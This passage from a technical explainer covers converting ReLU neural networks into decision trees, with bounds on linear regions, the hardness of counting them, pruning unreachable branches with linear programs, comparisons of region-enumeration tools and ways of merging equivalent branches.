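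R(n₁, d₁) × R(n₂, d₂) × ... × R(n_L, d_L).

Here dₖ is the smallest of the number of inputs and the widths of layers 1 to k. The bound uses dₖ instead of the number of inputs because a narrow layer passes on fewer numbers. If the first layer has only one unit, all later borders within a region are parallel, however many inputs there are. Serra and colleagues attribute this version of the bound to Montúfar (2017).

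For the running example, the bound is 3 × 3 = 9, but the actual number is 6. The bound allows the second layer to cut each of the three first-layer intervals into three pieces. But the interval x ≤ 0 stays whole because both first-layer units are off, the interval from 0 to 1 splits into two because only one unit is on, and the interval above 1 splits into three.

Serra and colleagues tightened the bound by accounting for units that are off. Sudjianto and colleagues' toy network, for example, has two inputs, two first-layer units and four second-layer units. The product bound is 4 × 11 = 44, because it allows 11 pieces in each of the four quarters created by the first layer. But the second layer can cut a quarter into at most five pieces if only one first-layer unit is on there, and cannot cut it at all if both are off. The tighter bound is therefore 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22, exactly the number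 of regions the network has.

It follows that a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers can never fill all 2^M leaves, however many inputs it has. If every unit in the first layer is off, the second layer's answers are fixed. Serra and colleagues prove a related result: when there are at least as many inputs as units in total, one wide layer can have more regions than several equal layers with the same number of units. (Leaky units never switch off completely, so the improved bound doesn't apply to them.)

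With few inputs, a deep network can have more regions than a single layer with the same number of units. Serra and colleagues quote a 2014 lower bound by Montúfar and colleagues on how many regions a deep network can have when its weights are chosen to produce many. For two inputs and three layers of eight units, the bound is 9,472 regions, while a single layer of 24 units can have at most 301.

Chang and colleagues state that the size of their pruned tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. This is true if the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are fixed, but the exponent in the product bound is the product of those two numbers. With four inputs and two hidden layers, doubling the width can multiply the bound by about 2^8 = 256.

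### How many regions real networks have

Trained networks have far fewer regions than the product bound allows. Serra and colleagues made the first exact counts, on networks with 22 units that classified handwritten digits. Hanin and Rolnick then studied the typical number of regions rather than the maximum. They proved that a network with random weights has, on average, at most (TN)^d/d! regions per unit of input volume, where N is the number of units, d is the number of inputs (no larger than N), and T is a constant that depends on the typical slopes and biases. The formula doesn't contain the number of layers. For the whole input space, they argue less formally that the average should be about N^d/d!, which is roughly the number for a single layer when N is much larger than d.

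In a network with one input, for example, a new region starts only where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. A unit can create many regions only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times, which rarely happens with random weights.

The theorem can also apply during training, but T may not stay small then, because training could make the slopes much steeper. Hanin and Rolnick therefore tested networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units. The estimate for these networks is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the product bound is about 148 million. The networks started with close to 4,608 regions. Hanin and Rolnick then trained them to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose, and rose further when there were more points, but never exceeded a small multiple of the starting value. With the most points, the networks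 failed to learn the labels at all.

Montens found similar growth by converting small trained networks to trees and pruning them. On a dataset with two inputs, the number of leaves grew roughly as N^1.99 for networks with one hidden layer and N^2.15 for those with five. On the iris data, which has four measurements per flower, the exponents were between 4.2 and 4.4. In both cases, the exponents are close to the number of inputs.

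Montens also gives a formula for the expected number of regions, 2 × R(N − 1, d), but it is wrong. For two units and one input it gives 4, although two points can divide a line into at most three intervals. The derivation treats each bias as the weight of an extra input and counts regions over all values of that input, including negative ones, even though the input is always 1. For large networks, the result is about twice the true number of regions for one layer.

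In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted every region of networks trained to separate three clusters of points. The table shows the average counts for networks with 16 units and four inputs, next to the improved bound of Serra and colleagues. Each case has 65,536 possible patterns.

| Layout | Average regions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
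| 2 layers of 8 | 2,245 | 26,569 |
| 4 layers of 4 | 448 | 16,645 |

At this size, the way units are divided into layers affects the number of regions, because a layer of four units often has several switched off and passes little to the next layer. The effect is smaller in wider networks. Four layers of 16 units averaged about 624,000 regions, roughly 8% fewer than the 679,121 of a single layer with 64 units. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick, whose argument assumes wide layers.

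These numbers roughly indicate which networks convert to a tree a person could read. Networks with four inputs and two layers of four units averaged 73 regions, which makes for a long but manageable tree. For a network with eight inputs and 128 units, trained on Californian house prices, Gaines and Bi could not finish the count and stopped at eight million regions. A single layer of that size would have about 1.5 trillion.

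Gaines and Bi also proved that, for almost all weights, the average number of flat sides per region is at most twice the number of inputs, no matter how many units or layers the network has. In the networks with 64 units and four inputs, the measured average was 7.85. Each activation pattern in these networks imposes 64 conditions on the input, but on average fewer than eight of them form the region's borders, and these imply all the others. A short list of conditions is therefore enough to describe a typical leaf, even in a tree with hundreds of thousands of leaves.

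### Why counting the leaves is hard

Knowing the size of the pruned tree before building it would be useful, but the bounds give only an upper limit, often a very loose one, and an exact count is hard to obtain. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) studied the problem of counting regions under six commonly used definitions of a region in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*.

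The definitions can give different counts for the same network. Each leaf of the pruned tree corresponds to an activation region, and counting these regions gives the highest number, which is six in the running example. Counting connected pieces on which the output follows one formula gives five, because the output is 0 on both sides of x = 0. Counting distinct formulas gives four, because the output is also 0 between 3/2 and 2. Some authors leave out regions without volume, such as the line a = b in the network for |a − b|, although the tree needs a leaf for that line. A published region count can therefore be lower than the number of leaves.

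Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, while those in the better-known class NP involve only deciding whether a solution exists. Most computer scientists consider a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem impossible, because it could be used to solve every problem in #P quickly.

The one-layer formula is easy to compute, but it gives only an upper limit for layers whose hyperplanes are in a special position, and these are the hard cases. For example, a layer with three inputs can have three units with pre-activations x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3. The formula allows eight patterns, but only six occur, one for each way to rank the inputs (the convention at zero settles ties). The pattern 110 cannot occur because it would require the circular ordering x1 > x2 > x3 ≥ x1.

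When there are more inputs and the units compare only some pairs, we can draw each input as a point and each comparison as a line between two points. Each activation pattern gives every line an arrow from the larger input to the smaller, and the pattern can occur exactly when the arrows form no loop. Counting the loop-free ways to direct the lines is #P-complete, so counting the regions of a one-layer network is at least as hard in general.

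Estimating the number is also hard in many cases. Stargalla and colleagues show that even approximating it very roughly is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Their proof covers only the four definitions based on the network's output, not activation regions, so a good way to estimate the number of leaves may still exist. For one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a fast approximation is possible under any of the definitions.

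The difficulty comes from the number of patterns rather than from checking each one. Stargalla and colleagues show how to decide in polynomial time whether a given pattern occurs, by computing the effective weights and solving a series of linear programs.

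## Finding and removing the unreachable branches

A program can prune the tree while building it. Before creating a branch, the program checks whether any input could reach it. If none could, the program leaves out the branch and everything below it. Each check is a small optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

### Checking a single test

Every node has a list of inequalities, one for each split on the path from the root. At that node, the next unit's pre-activation z is a linear function of the input, so two linear programs can find its smallest and largest values under these inequalities. The procedure is:

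1. Compute the next unit's effective weights from the signs recorded so far.
2. Minimise and maximise z under the inequalities on the list.
3. If z can be positive and can also be zero or negative, create a test with two branches. Add z > 0 to the list for the yes branch and z ≤ 0 to the list for the no branch.
4. If only one answer is possible, record it and go on to the next unit without creating a test.

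In step 4, the program doesn't add an inequality to the list, because those already there imply the sign. It still has to record the sign, since the effective weights of later layers depend on it.

In the layer with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 + 1, the first two tests both split because x1 and x2 can take any values, which gives four nodes. At the node where x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, the linear program minimises x1 + x2 + 1 under those constraints. The minimum is 1, so the third test is forced. At the other three nodes, x1 + x2 + 1 can have either sign, so the tree has 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 leaves.

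The conditions for the missing pattern 110, x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and −x1 − x2 − 1 ≥ 0, add up to −1 ≥ 0, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees a similar proof for every contradictory list of linear inequalities, using non-negative multipliers that make the inputs cancel in the sum and leave a false inequality between numbers. Solvers can output these multipliers, so a short separate program can verify each pruning step.

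### Pruning during growth or afterwards

Montens distinguishes passive pruning, which builds the full tree and then cuts it back, from active pruning, which checks each branch before creating it. Both give the same tree because adding a condition can only reduce the set of inputs that reach a node, so nothing below an unreachable branch is reachable.

Active pruning can take far less work than passive pruning. For one layer of 20 units with two inputs, passive pruning starts from a tree with 1,048,576 leaves, while active pruning examines at most 1,350 tests and produces at most 211 leaves. In the running example, active pruning examines 11 of the 15 tests.

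Storing one input known to reach each node halves the number of linear programs. Computing z for that input shows that one of the two signs is possible, so only the other sign needs a linear program. For instance, the point (1, 1) reaches the node where x1 and x2 are both positive. At that point x1 + x2 + 1 is 3, so only the minimum needs to be computed. If the linear program finds an input that gives z the other sign, that input becomes the stored point for the new branch.

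Montens works through a network with two inputs and five leaky ReLU units, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The full tree has 32 leaves, and five lines in general position divide the plane into 16 regions, but the tree that Montens prints before adding the class labels has 22 leaves. The last unit's branches seem not to have been checked for reachability, since four lines make 11 regions and the tree keeps both branches of the fifth test in each.

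One of the six surplus leaves is 01000. Three of its conditions already contradict one another:

- Unit 1 is off: 3.6098·x1 − 0.0624·x2 − 0.1995 ≤ 0
- Unit 2 is on: 0.6497·x1 − 0.7927·x2 − 0.5587 > 0
- Unit 5 is off: 0.2922·x1 − 1.9378·x2 − 0.2310 ≤ 0

If all three conditions held, subtracting 0.147 times the first left-hand side and 0.404 times the third from the second would give a positive number. But the inputs cancel, apart from rounding, leaving −0.436. As with pattern 110, any two of the conditions can hold together.

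Montens's final tree, with class labels, does have the correct 16 regions. One class has the higher score throughout four of them, so the tree compares the two class scores only in the other 12, giving 28 leaves in total.

### The algorithm of Chang and colleagues

Chang and colleagues designed their algorithm for networks that control machines by choosing one of several actions. It prunes during growth and treats the choice of action in the same way as the sign tests. At each node it keeps two formulas for every hidden unit, one for the pre-activation and one for the output after ReLU. The output formula is:

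- the pre-activation formula, if z is positive for every input at the node
- 0, if z is zero or negative for every input at the node
- undefined, if both are possible

A later unit's pre-activation stays undefined until all the outputs it depends on have a formula. The algorithm then applies the first of these rules that fits:

- **Hidden units:** if a unit with a defined pre-activation can be either on or off, split on its sign.
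- **Classes:** if no such unit is left, but two classes can each have the highest score, split on the difference between their scores.
- **Leaves:** if only one class can have the highest score, create a leaf with that class.

If a unit's pre-activation is undefined, some earlier unit is still undecided. The rule for hidden units applies to that earlier unit first, which keeps the tests in the right order.

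Chang and colleagues give a small example network whose three classes have scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, b). The rule for hidden units splits the root on the sign of b. The rule for leaves then applies where b ≤ 0, and the rule for classes adds a split at b = 0.001 where b > 0.

Chang and colleagues prove that the pruned tree and the network choose the same class for every input, provided they break ties in the same way. The proof extends the layer-by-layer induction used for the full tree to cover forced tests. A unit that can only be on outputs its pre-activation, and a unit that can only be off outputs 0, so the formulas remain correct without a test.

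The printed algorithm needlessly recomputes every formula at every node. A sign that is forced at one node is also forced at all the nodes below it, because every input that reaches them has passed through that node, so an implementation can pass the sign down instead of checking it again.

### Tree sizes and the meaning of "polynomial"

Chang and colleagues converted controllers for two standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, the network receives the position and velocity of an underpowered car and chooses among three actions to get it up a hill. In CartPole, it receives four measurements of a cart with a pole balanced on it and pushes the cart left or right. Every conversion took less than 60 seconds. A MountainCar network with a single hidden unit became a tree with three leaves.

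Chang and colleagues also estimated how large each tree would be if every path had a split for every unit. Pruning eliminated a larger percentage of leaves in networks with more layers. The CartPole trees grew faster with network size than the MountainCar trees, which they attribute to CartPole's larger number of inputs.

Their size theorem supports this explanation. For a network with d inputs, L hidden layers of n₁ to n_L units, and K classes, the number of nodes in the pruned tree is at most of the order of

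(n₁^d / d!) × (n₂^d / d!) × ... × (n_L^d / d!) × 2^K.

The factors for the hidden layers approximate the one-layer formula R(n, d). The factor 2^K accounts for the choice of class. Each comparison between two classes eliminates one of them, so a path has at most K − 1 comparisons, and each activation region is split into at most 2^(K−1) leaves.

The table applies this reasoning to four of the layouts Chang and colleagues used, with R(n, d) instead of the approximation. The last column gives upper limits, and the actual trees may be much smaller.

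| Task | Hidden layers | Leaves without pruning | Upper limit with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 64 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 8,324 |
| MountainCar | 64, 64 | 1.4 × 10^39 | 17.3 million |
| CartPole | 8 | 512 | 326 |
| CartPole | 8, 8 | 131,072 | 53,138 |

The growth that Chang and colleagues call polynomial is polynomial only in the layer widths. Two layers of 64 units have at most 4.3 million activation regions with MountainCar's two inputs, but up to 461 billion with CartPole's four. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of classes. This hardly matters for three actions, but it makes the bound useless for an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

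In a simplified version of the theorem, the exponent of the largest width is the number of inputs, d, times the number of layers. The layer count includes the input and output layers, so for two hidden layers the exponent is 4d instead of 2d. This version still gives an upper limit for wide layers, but a much looser one.

The same exponent appears in the running time of other exact methods. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an algorithm that lists all activation regions with nonzero volume, layer by layer. For layers of width n, its running time is n raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network's description.

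### Input limits and cheaper checks

Adding the input limits to the list at the root removes more branches and guarantees that every linear program has a finite answer.

Input limits also allow a quick check that often makes the linear program unnecessary. Setting each input to the end of its range that makes z smaller gives a lower bound on z, and setting each to the other end gives an upper bound. If x1 and x2 both lie between −3 and 3, then x1 + x2 + 1 lies between −5 and 7, so it could have either sign. But after the answers x1 > 0 and x2 > 0, both inputs lie between 0 and 3. The sum then lies between 1 and 7, so the test is forced.

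These interval bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so pruning with them never removes a reachable branch. They work less well when the conditions on the path are oblique. Such conditions cut corners off the box of possible inputs, but interval bounds ignore these cuts because they treat each input separately. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Hyperlyve* while proving that control systems are stable. The box around an oblique region was often much larger than the region, which made their quick bounds inconclusive. They therefore compute the quick bound first and solve a linear program only if it fails to settle the question.

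Training data can further reduce the number of linear programs to solve. If two training examples reach a node and give different answers to its test, both branches are reachable and no linear program is needed. But an answer that never occurs in the data may still be possible, and in that case removing its branch would make the tree inexact.

### Units that never change sign

Within the input limits, some units may always be on or always off. Suppose x in the running example lies between 0.25 and 1.75. Then z1 = x is always positive. The second unit's output h2 is at most 0.75, so z4 = h2 − 1 is always negative. Removing the levels for the first and fourth units leaves a tree with four leaves instead of 16, all of them reachable. The network also simplifies to y = 2·max(0, x − 2·h2 − 1/2).

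Finding such units is harder than checking a single node. At a node, all the earlier signs are fixed, so z is linear, but over the whole input range the earlier units switch on and off. The usual method is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Here each unit has a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. These programs can take very long to solve, and the earlier approach needed a separate one to minimise or maximise each unit's pre-activation.

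Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, found a faster way to identify units that are always on or always off. A unit is not fixed if one input turns it on and another turns it off. They first run the training data through the network, which rules out many units. They then repeatedly search for an input that puts as many of the remaining units as possible into a state not yet seen. Once no input can put any of them into a new state, every unit that has shown only one state must be fixed. This takes at most N + 1 rounds for N units, and modern solvers can combine the rounds into a single run. The median speed-up over the previous method was 83 times on networks for handwritten digits and 183 times on networks for small colour photographs.

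A unit that is always off can be removed. One that is always on is linear, so its weights can be merged into the next layer's. Serra, Yu and colleagues could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections from digit classifiers without changing the output for any valid image. The classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights, set low enough not to reduce accuracy.

Each removed unit halves the full tree, but this helps little with a large network. If a network with 200 hidden units loses 20% of them, its full tree shrinks from 2^200 leaves to 2^160. The pruned tree doesn't shrink, because the node-by-node procedure would have found the same units forced at every node. Removing a unit beforehand still saves work, because a single calculation replaces a check at every node on that unit's level.

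More recently, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) looks beyond individual units and aims to reduce the total number of linear regions in a bounded domain, because this number strongly affects how hard it is to solve optimisation problems that contain a ReLU network.

### Conditions that other conditions imply

Even after pruning, a path can contain redundant conditions. In the running example, the path to leaf 1101 contains x > 0, x > 1, x ≥ 3/2 and x > 2, and the last implies the others. With several inputs, redundant conditions are harder to spot, but one linear program per condition can identify them. To test whether z > 0 is redundant, the program minimises z under the other conditions. If the minimum is positive, z > 0 is redundant and can be removed.

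The program has to remove conditions one at a time. If two units have the same zero line, for example, each condition may imply the other, and removing both at once would make the region too large.

Short lists of conditions make later linear programs faster and leaves easier to read. Gaines and Bi's result on the sides of a region implies that most lists can be made short. But only the list at a node can be shortened. The tests themselves have to stay in the tree because they separate leaves from one another.

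### Strict inequalities and rounding

The yes branch requires z > 0, but linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so the condition becomes z ≥ 0. This can keep a branch that no input can reach. Suppose two units both have pre-activation x. If the first answer is yes, x is positive, so the second must also be yes. But the linear program finds that the minimum of x under x ≥ 0 is 0, which satisfies the no condition x ≤ 0, so the no branch is kept.

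To handle the strict inequalities, we add a variable t to the linear program and require every pre-activation that must be positive to be at least t. We then maximise t, capping it at 1 to keep the answer finite. The branch is reachable exactly when the maximum is above zero. In the example, the "no" branch requires x ≥ t and x ≤ 0, so t can't exceed 0 and we can remove the branch.

Yarbrough and colleagues instead compute the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region and discard the region if the radius is below a small tolerance. This removes regions without volume, such as the line a = b in the network for |a − b|, which is harmless if a neighbouring leaf covers the line. However, the check would also discard a real region thinner than the tolerance. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds every region, but the proof doesn't account for this tolerance.

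Solvers also round their results, so a program can misjudge whether a branch is reachable. Removing a reachable branch gives some inputs the wrong formula, which is worse than keeping an unreachable one, since that only adds a leaf that no input uses. It is therefore safer to prune only if z stays farther from zero than the solver's tolerance, which is often around one millionth. For stronger assurance, the program can check the multipliers from Farkas' lemma in exact fractions. This is possible because computers store the weights as fractions whose denominators are powers of two. When the inputs are bounded, the program can also bound any remainder left by rounding the multipliers.

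An exact tree represents the same mathematical function as the network with its stored weights, although rounding makes both differ slightly from that function when they run. Verification tools have a similar limit. Yarbrough and colleagues want to prove that a quantity is negative everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. A computer can't reliably distinguish tiny negative numbers from zero, so they exclude a zone of 10^-6 around the origin. They put the zones for two competing tools at about 10^-4 and 10^-2.

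### Moving from region to region

Another way to find the reachable leaves is to start in one region and cross its borders into the neighbouring ones. Stargalla and colleagues list several such algorithms, including one by Gaines and Bi. Each flat side of a region, called a facet, lies on the zero set of some unit. Crossing the facet switches that unit on or off, which gives the neighbour's activation pattern. If several units are zero on the same facet, the algorithm has to switch them all at once. The search ends when every facet leads to a region already found or out of the input range.

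In the running example, the search could start at x = 0.75, where the pattern is 1010. Crossing x = 1/2 switches off the third unit and gives 1000, and then crossing x = 0 gives 0000. Moving right from the start, the search crosses x = 1, 3/2 and 2 and finds 1110, 1100 and 1101. It finds all six regions in five crossings, without considering the other ten patterns.

The program builds a tree from the resulting list of patterns by adding them one by one. For each pattern, it follows the answers from the root and creates any missing branches. A test that ends up with only one branch has only one possible answer at that point in the tree, so it can be left out.

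*Hyperlyve* combines border crossing with the layered structure of the tree. It first finds the regions made by the first layer, then searches each of these for the regions made by the second, and so on. Regions with different parents never overlap, so many processor cores can work on them without coordinating. Yarbrough and colleagues compared it with two earlier tools, RPM (2025) and Relucent (2026), on a 64-core processor with a one-hour limit. The times below are in seconds.

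| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

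Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speed-up of more than 150 times, which matches their comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. Compared with RPM on the same network, the speed-up is about 44 times. On all three of their test networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, one of the older tools was faster. Those are the networks whose trees a person might hope to read, so the choice of tool hardly matters if the goal is a readable tree.

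RPM gives a wrong result on the Lorenz network because it relies on the assumption that the units' zero sets are in general position, but many of them meet at the origin in this network. Yarbrough and colleagues build their networks this way on purpose, because the function they need must have its lowest point at the origin.

The region counts also show that the number of hidden units is a poor predictor of the tree's size. Rejoin has four times as many hidden units as LunarLander and the same number of inputs, but almost 8,700 times as many regions. ACAS Xu has only 39,835 regions, although Hanin and Rolnick's rough formula, N^d/d!, gives about 20 billion for a network of its size. One reason is that the formula covers the whole input space, while the tools count only regions within a bounded range.

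Growing the tree unit by unit takes at most one check per unit for each region, or up to 12 million checks for ACAS Xu. *Hyperlyve* finds all the facets of a region at once with Quickhull, a standard algorithm for computing the corners and sides of polyhedra. In the worst case, Quickhull's running time for m conditions and d inputs grows like m^⌊d/2⌋. With 50 conditions, that is 2,500 for four inputs but 6.25 million for eight. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore expect linear programs to become the better choice as the number of inputs grows.

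Some questions concern only part of the input space and can be answered without finding every region. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with networks whose zero set is meant to separate a system's safe states from its unsafe ones. Its algorithm crosses only the facets that this boundary passes through, so it visits only the regions along the boundary. It is guaranteed to find all of them only if the boundary is connected. If the boundary consists of two separate closed curves, the search needs a starting region on each.

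## Merging reachable branches that compute the same thing

Pruning removes the branches that no input can reach, but some of the remaining tests may not affect the output. In the running example, the pruned tree starts by comparing x with 0. The output is 0 for x ≤ 0 and also for x between 0 and 1/2, so this comparison is unnecessary. A linear program doesn't detect this, because inputs reach both sides of the test.

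### From six leaves to five

The leaf for x ≤ 0 hangs directly from the root, while the leaf for 0 < x ≤ 1/2 lies two tests further down. To merge them, a program first has to rearrange the tree so that they become siblings:

1. Move x > 1 to the root. It belongs to the same layer as x > 0, so the two can swap places. Above 1, the answer to x > 0 is always yes, so only inputs up to 1 still need that test.
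2. For inputs up to 1, move the comparison with 1/2 above the comparison with 0. Above 1/2, x > 0 is again forced. Up to 1/2, it now separates two sibling leaves that both return 0.
3. Replace x > 0 and its two leaves with a single leaf that returns 0.

The new tree has four tests and five leaves, and its longest path has three tests instead of four.

| Inputs | Leaf function |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 1/2 | 0 |
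| 1/2 < x ≤ 1 | 2x − 1 |
| 1 < x < 3/2 | 3 − 2x |
| 3/2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 0 |
| x > 2 | x − 2 |

No tree can compute this function with fewer than five leaves. Every test compares x with a number, so the inputs that reach a leaf form an interval. The slope of the output changes at 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 2, and no leaf's interval can extend across any of these points because a leaf function has only one slope. The tree therefore needs at least five leaves, and a binary tree with five leaves always has four tests.

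The function 0 appears twice because other pieces lie between its two intervals. A decision diagram needs only one copy, since several branches can lead to the same leaf. The diagram has four leaves, 0, 2x − 1, 3 − 2x and x − 2, but still needs four tests, one for each change of slope.

### Why neighbouring regions can share a formula

When an input crosses the border where a unit switches on, the leaf function changes by a constant multiple of that unit's pre-activation. The multiple depends on the weights and slopes between the unit and the output. If this multiple is zero, the leaf functions on both sides are equal. At x = 0 the first unit switches on, but it feeds only the third unit, which is off there, so the leaf function doesn't change. At x = 1/2 the third unit, which has output weight 2, switches on, so the leaf function gains 2(x − 1/2) = 2x − 1.

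The multiple could also be zero because several contributions cancel, but this almost never happens with trained weights. Two subtrees can still compute the same function where all the units of a later layer are off, because the borders from earlier layers then have no effect on the output. This is most likely in networks with narrow layers, such as the running example, and doesn't happen with leaky units, which never switch off completely. Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on converting networks to trees, considers equivalent subtrees very unlikely in a real network because cancellation is so rare, but this underestimates the effect of units that are off.

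A program can find such regions before it reaches the output layer. In both regions below 1/2, the second layer outputs h3 = h4 = 0. If the network had more layers, they would have the same formulas in both regions, so merging the regions at this point would avoid unfolding those layers twice.

Comparing two leaf functions only requires comparing their weights and constants. Rounding can make equal functions differ in the last digits, so the program needs either exact fractions or a small tolerance. Using a tolerance may introduce small errors.

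Regions without volume are an exception, because different formulas can give the same output everywhere on them. In the network for |a − b|, the line a = b has its own leaf, which computes 0. A neighbouring leaf computes b − a, which is also 0 on that line, so the two leaves can merge. The tree then has one test and two leaves.

### Removing tests and changing their order

A test is redundant if one of its subtrees also gives the right output for the inputs that take the other branch. The program can then delete the test and send all inputs to that subtree. The root of the six-leaf tree, x > 0, meets this condition. If inputs with x ≤ 0 enter the yes-subtree, they fail the comparisons with 1 and 1/2 and reach a leaf that returns 0, which is the correct output. Deleting the root therefore gives the five-leaf tree in a single step.

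Schlüter describes a simpler procedure that considers only tests with a leaf on each side. It works from the bottom of the tree up, so a newly merged leaf can take part in the next merge. In an example with eight leaves and three classes, it removes three of the four lowest tests and then one of the two above them, reducing the tree to four leaves. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes. In preliminary experiments, merging rarely continued for many levels, but most of a tree's nodes are near the bottom anyway.

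Reordering tests can create more siblings to merge. A test from a later layer can move above an earlier test only if the same inequality gives the later unit's correct sign whether the earlier test is true or false. For x ≤ 1, the third unit's rule is x − 1/2 if the first unit is on and −1/2 if it is off. The inequality x > 1/2 works in both cases, since the first unit is off only when x ≤ 0, where the inequality is false.

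However, the third unit's test can't move to the root, because the unit is on only between 1/2 and 3/2, and no single comparison describes that interval. A tree can still compare x with 1/2 at the root, but a yes would not mean that the third unit is on.

The order of operations in the network itself can also matter. Schlüter gives the example of taking the larger of two ReLU outputs, which is equivalent to taking the larger of the two pre-activations first:

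max(ReLU(a), ReLU(b)) = ReLU(max(a, b))

The left side has two sign tests and one comparison, which give eight patterns, but inputs can reach only five of them. The right side has one comparison and one sign test, which give four patterns. For a 2 × 2 max-pooling patch, applying ReLU first takes four sign tests and three comparisons, giving 128 paths before pruning, while taking the maximum first gives 16. The output values stay the same because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Schlüter knows of no general automatic way to find such rearrangements, but the change is easy to make by hand in convolutional networks that apply max pooling and ReLU in direct succession.

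### Merging regions with a convex union

Control engineers had a similar difficulty with model predictive controllers, which choose each action by solving an optimisation problem. For many systems, engineers can solve this optimisation problem in advance for every possible state. The solution is a piecewise linear function, often with many regions that the controller has to store and search.

Two regions with the same function can merge into one if their union is convex, since a list of linear inequalities always describes a convex set. To check this, a program keeps each condition of either region that also holds throughout the other. The union is convex if every input that satisfies the kept conditions lies in one of the two regions. For x ≤ 0 and 0 < x ≤ 1/2, the only kept condition is x ≤ 1/2, and every input that satisfies it lies in one of the regions, so they can merge. For x ≤ 1/2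 and 3/2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the only kept condition is x ≤ 2. These regions can't merge because x = 1 satisfies that condition but lies in neither.

Merging regions one pair at a time can stop before reaching the fewest possible regions. Suppose nine equal squares form a 3 × 3 grid and all have the same function. A program could merge the eight outer squares into four dominoes arranged in a pinwheel around the central square. No two of the resulting five regions have a convex union, although all nine squares together form one large square.

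Geyer, Torrisi and Morari, in *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements*, avoid this problem with a branch-and-bound search, which explores combinations systematically and abandons those that can't beat the best solution so far. The search is guaranteed to find the smallest number of regions. The method starts from the cells into which a set of hyperplanes divides the space. Each cell's marking records which side of each hyperplane it is on.

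For a network with one hidden layer, the cells are the activation regions and the markings are the activation patterns. If we fix some signs and leave the others free, the matching regions always form a convex set. With three units, for example, all regions whose patterns start with 1 and end with 0 have a convex union. The search can therefore work with the markings alone, without solving more linear programs.

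This method suits deeper networks less well, because a later unit's border can bend where it meets an earlier unit's border. Extending each straight piece across the whole input space would produce suitable hyperplanes, but it would also cut other regions into many extra cells.

### Sharing leaves and subtrees

A tree may need more leaves than there are regions, even if the number of regions is minimal. The function max(0, a, b) has three convex regions, one each for the formulas 0, a and b. Every straight line in the plane cuts through the inside of at least one of them, so the first test always splits a region. The smallest tree has four leaves. It compares a with b and then tests the sign of the larger, which gives two leaves that return 0. A decision diagram can use a single leaf for both.

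Schlüter and colleagues use such diagrams to represent networks and call them typed affine decision structures. The tests are linear inequalities and the leaves hold linear functions. "Typed" means that each diagram has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. These numbers determine which diagrams can be added together or applied one after the other.

If two nodes compute the same function, the program redirects every branch that enters one of them to the other, then deletes any nodes that have become unreachable. The deleted node must not lie below the one that stays, because redirecting its incoming branches would create a loop. In the six-leaf tree, the root computes the same function as its yes-subtree, so this rule removes the root. It also merges the two remaining leaves that return 0, giving the diagram with four tests and four leaves.

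The program can check whether two nodes are equivalent by subtracting one node's subtree from the other's. It attaches a copy of one subtree to every leaf of the other, subtracts the leaf functions and prunes the result. The nodes are equivalent if the difference is zero at every reachable leaf. The work can grow with the product of the two subtrees' sizes. Schlüter and colleagues' software uses heuristics to find equivalent nodes, so it may miss some.

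Sharing also makes pruning harder, because several paths can lead to the same node. Suppose two paths lead to the test x > 2, and one of them already requires x < 3/2. The answer on that path is always no, but on the other path it may be yes, so the test has to stay. The program can remove a shared test only if every path leading to it forces the same answer.

Standard decision diagrams for logical functions test their variables in a fixed order, so each function has only one fully reduced diagram, and two functions are equal exactly when their diagrams are identical. Schlüter and colleagues explain that a fixed order doesn't work well for ReLU networks because the tests depend on one another and the later ones are usually different on every path. Ten units can produce up to 1,023 different tests, so a diagram with one level for each could have as many as 2^1023 paths. In general, a fixed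 order can make the size of the diagram doubly exponential in the number of units.

Binary networks, whose signals take only two values, are better suited to standard decision diagrams because all tests can refer to the same input bits. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) converts each unit into a logical circuit and connects the circuits in the same way as the units. The combined circuit may still be hard to analyse, so the method compiles it into a sentential decision diagram, which supports efficient explanation and verification.

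### Merging by class label

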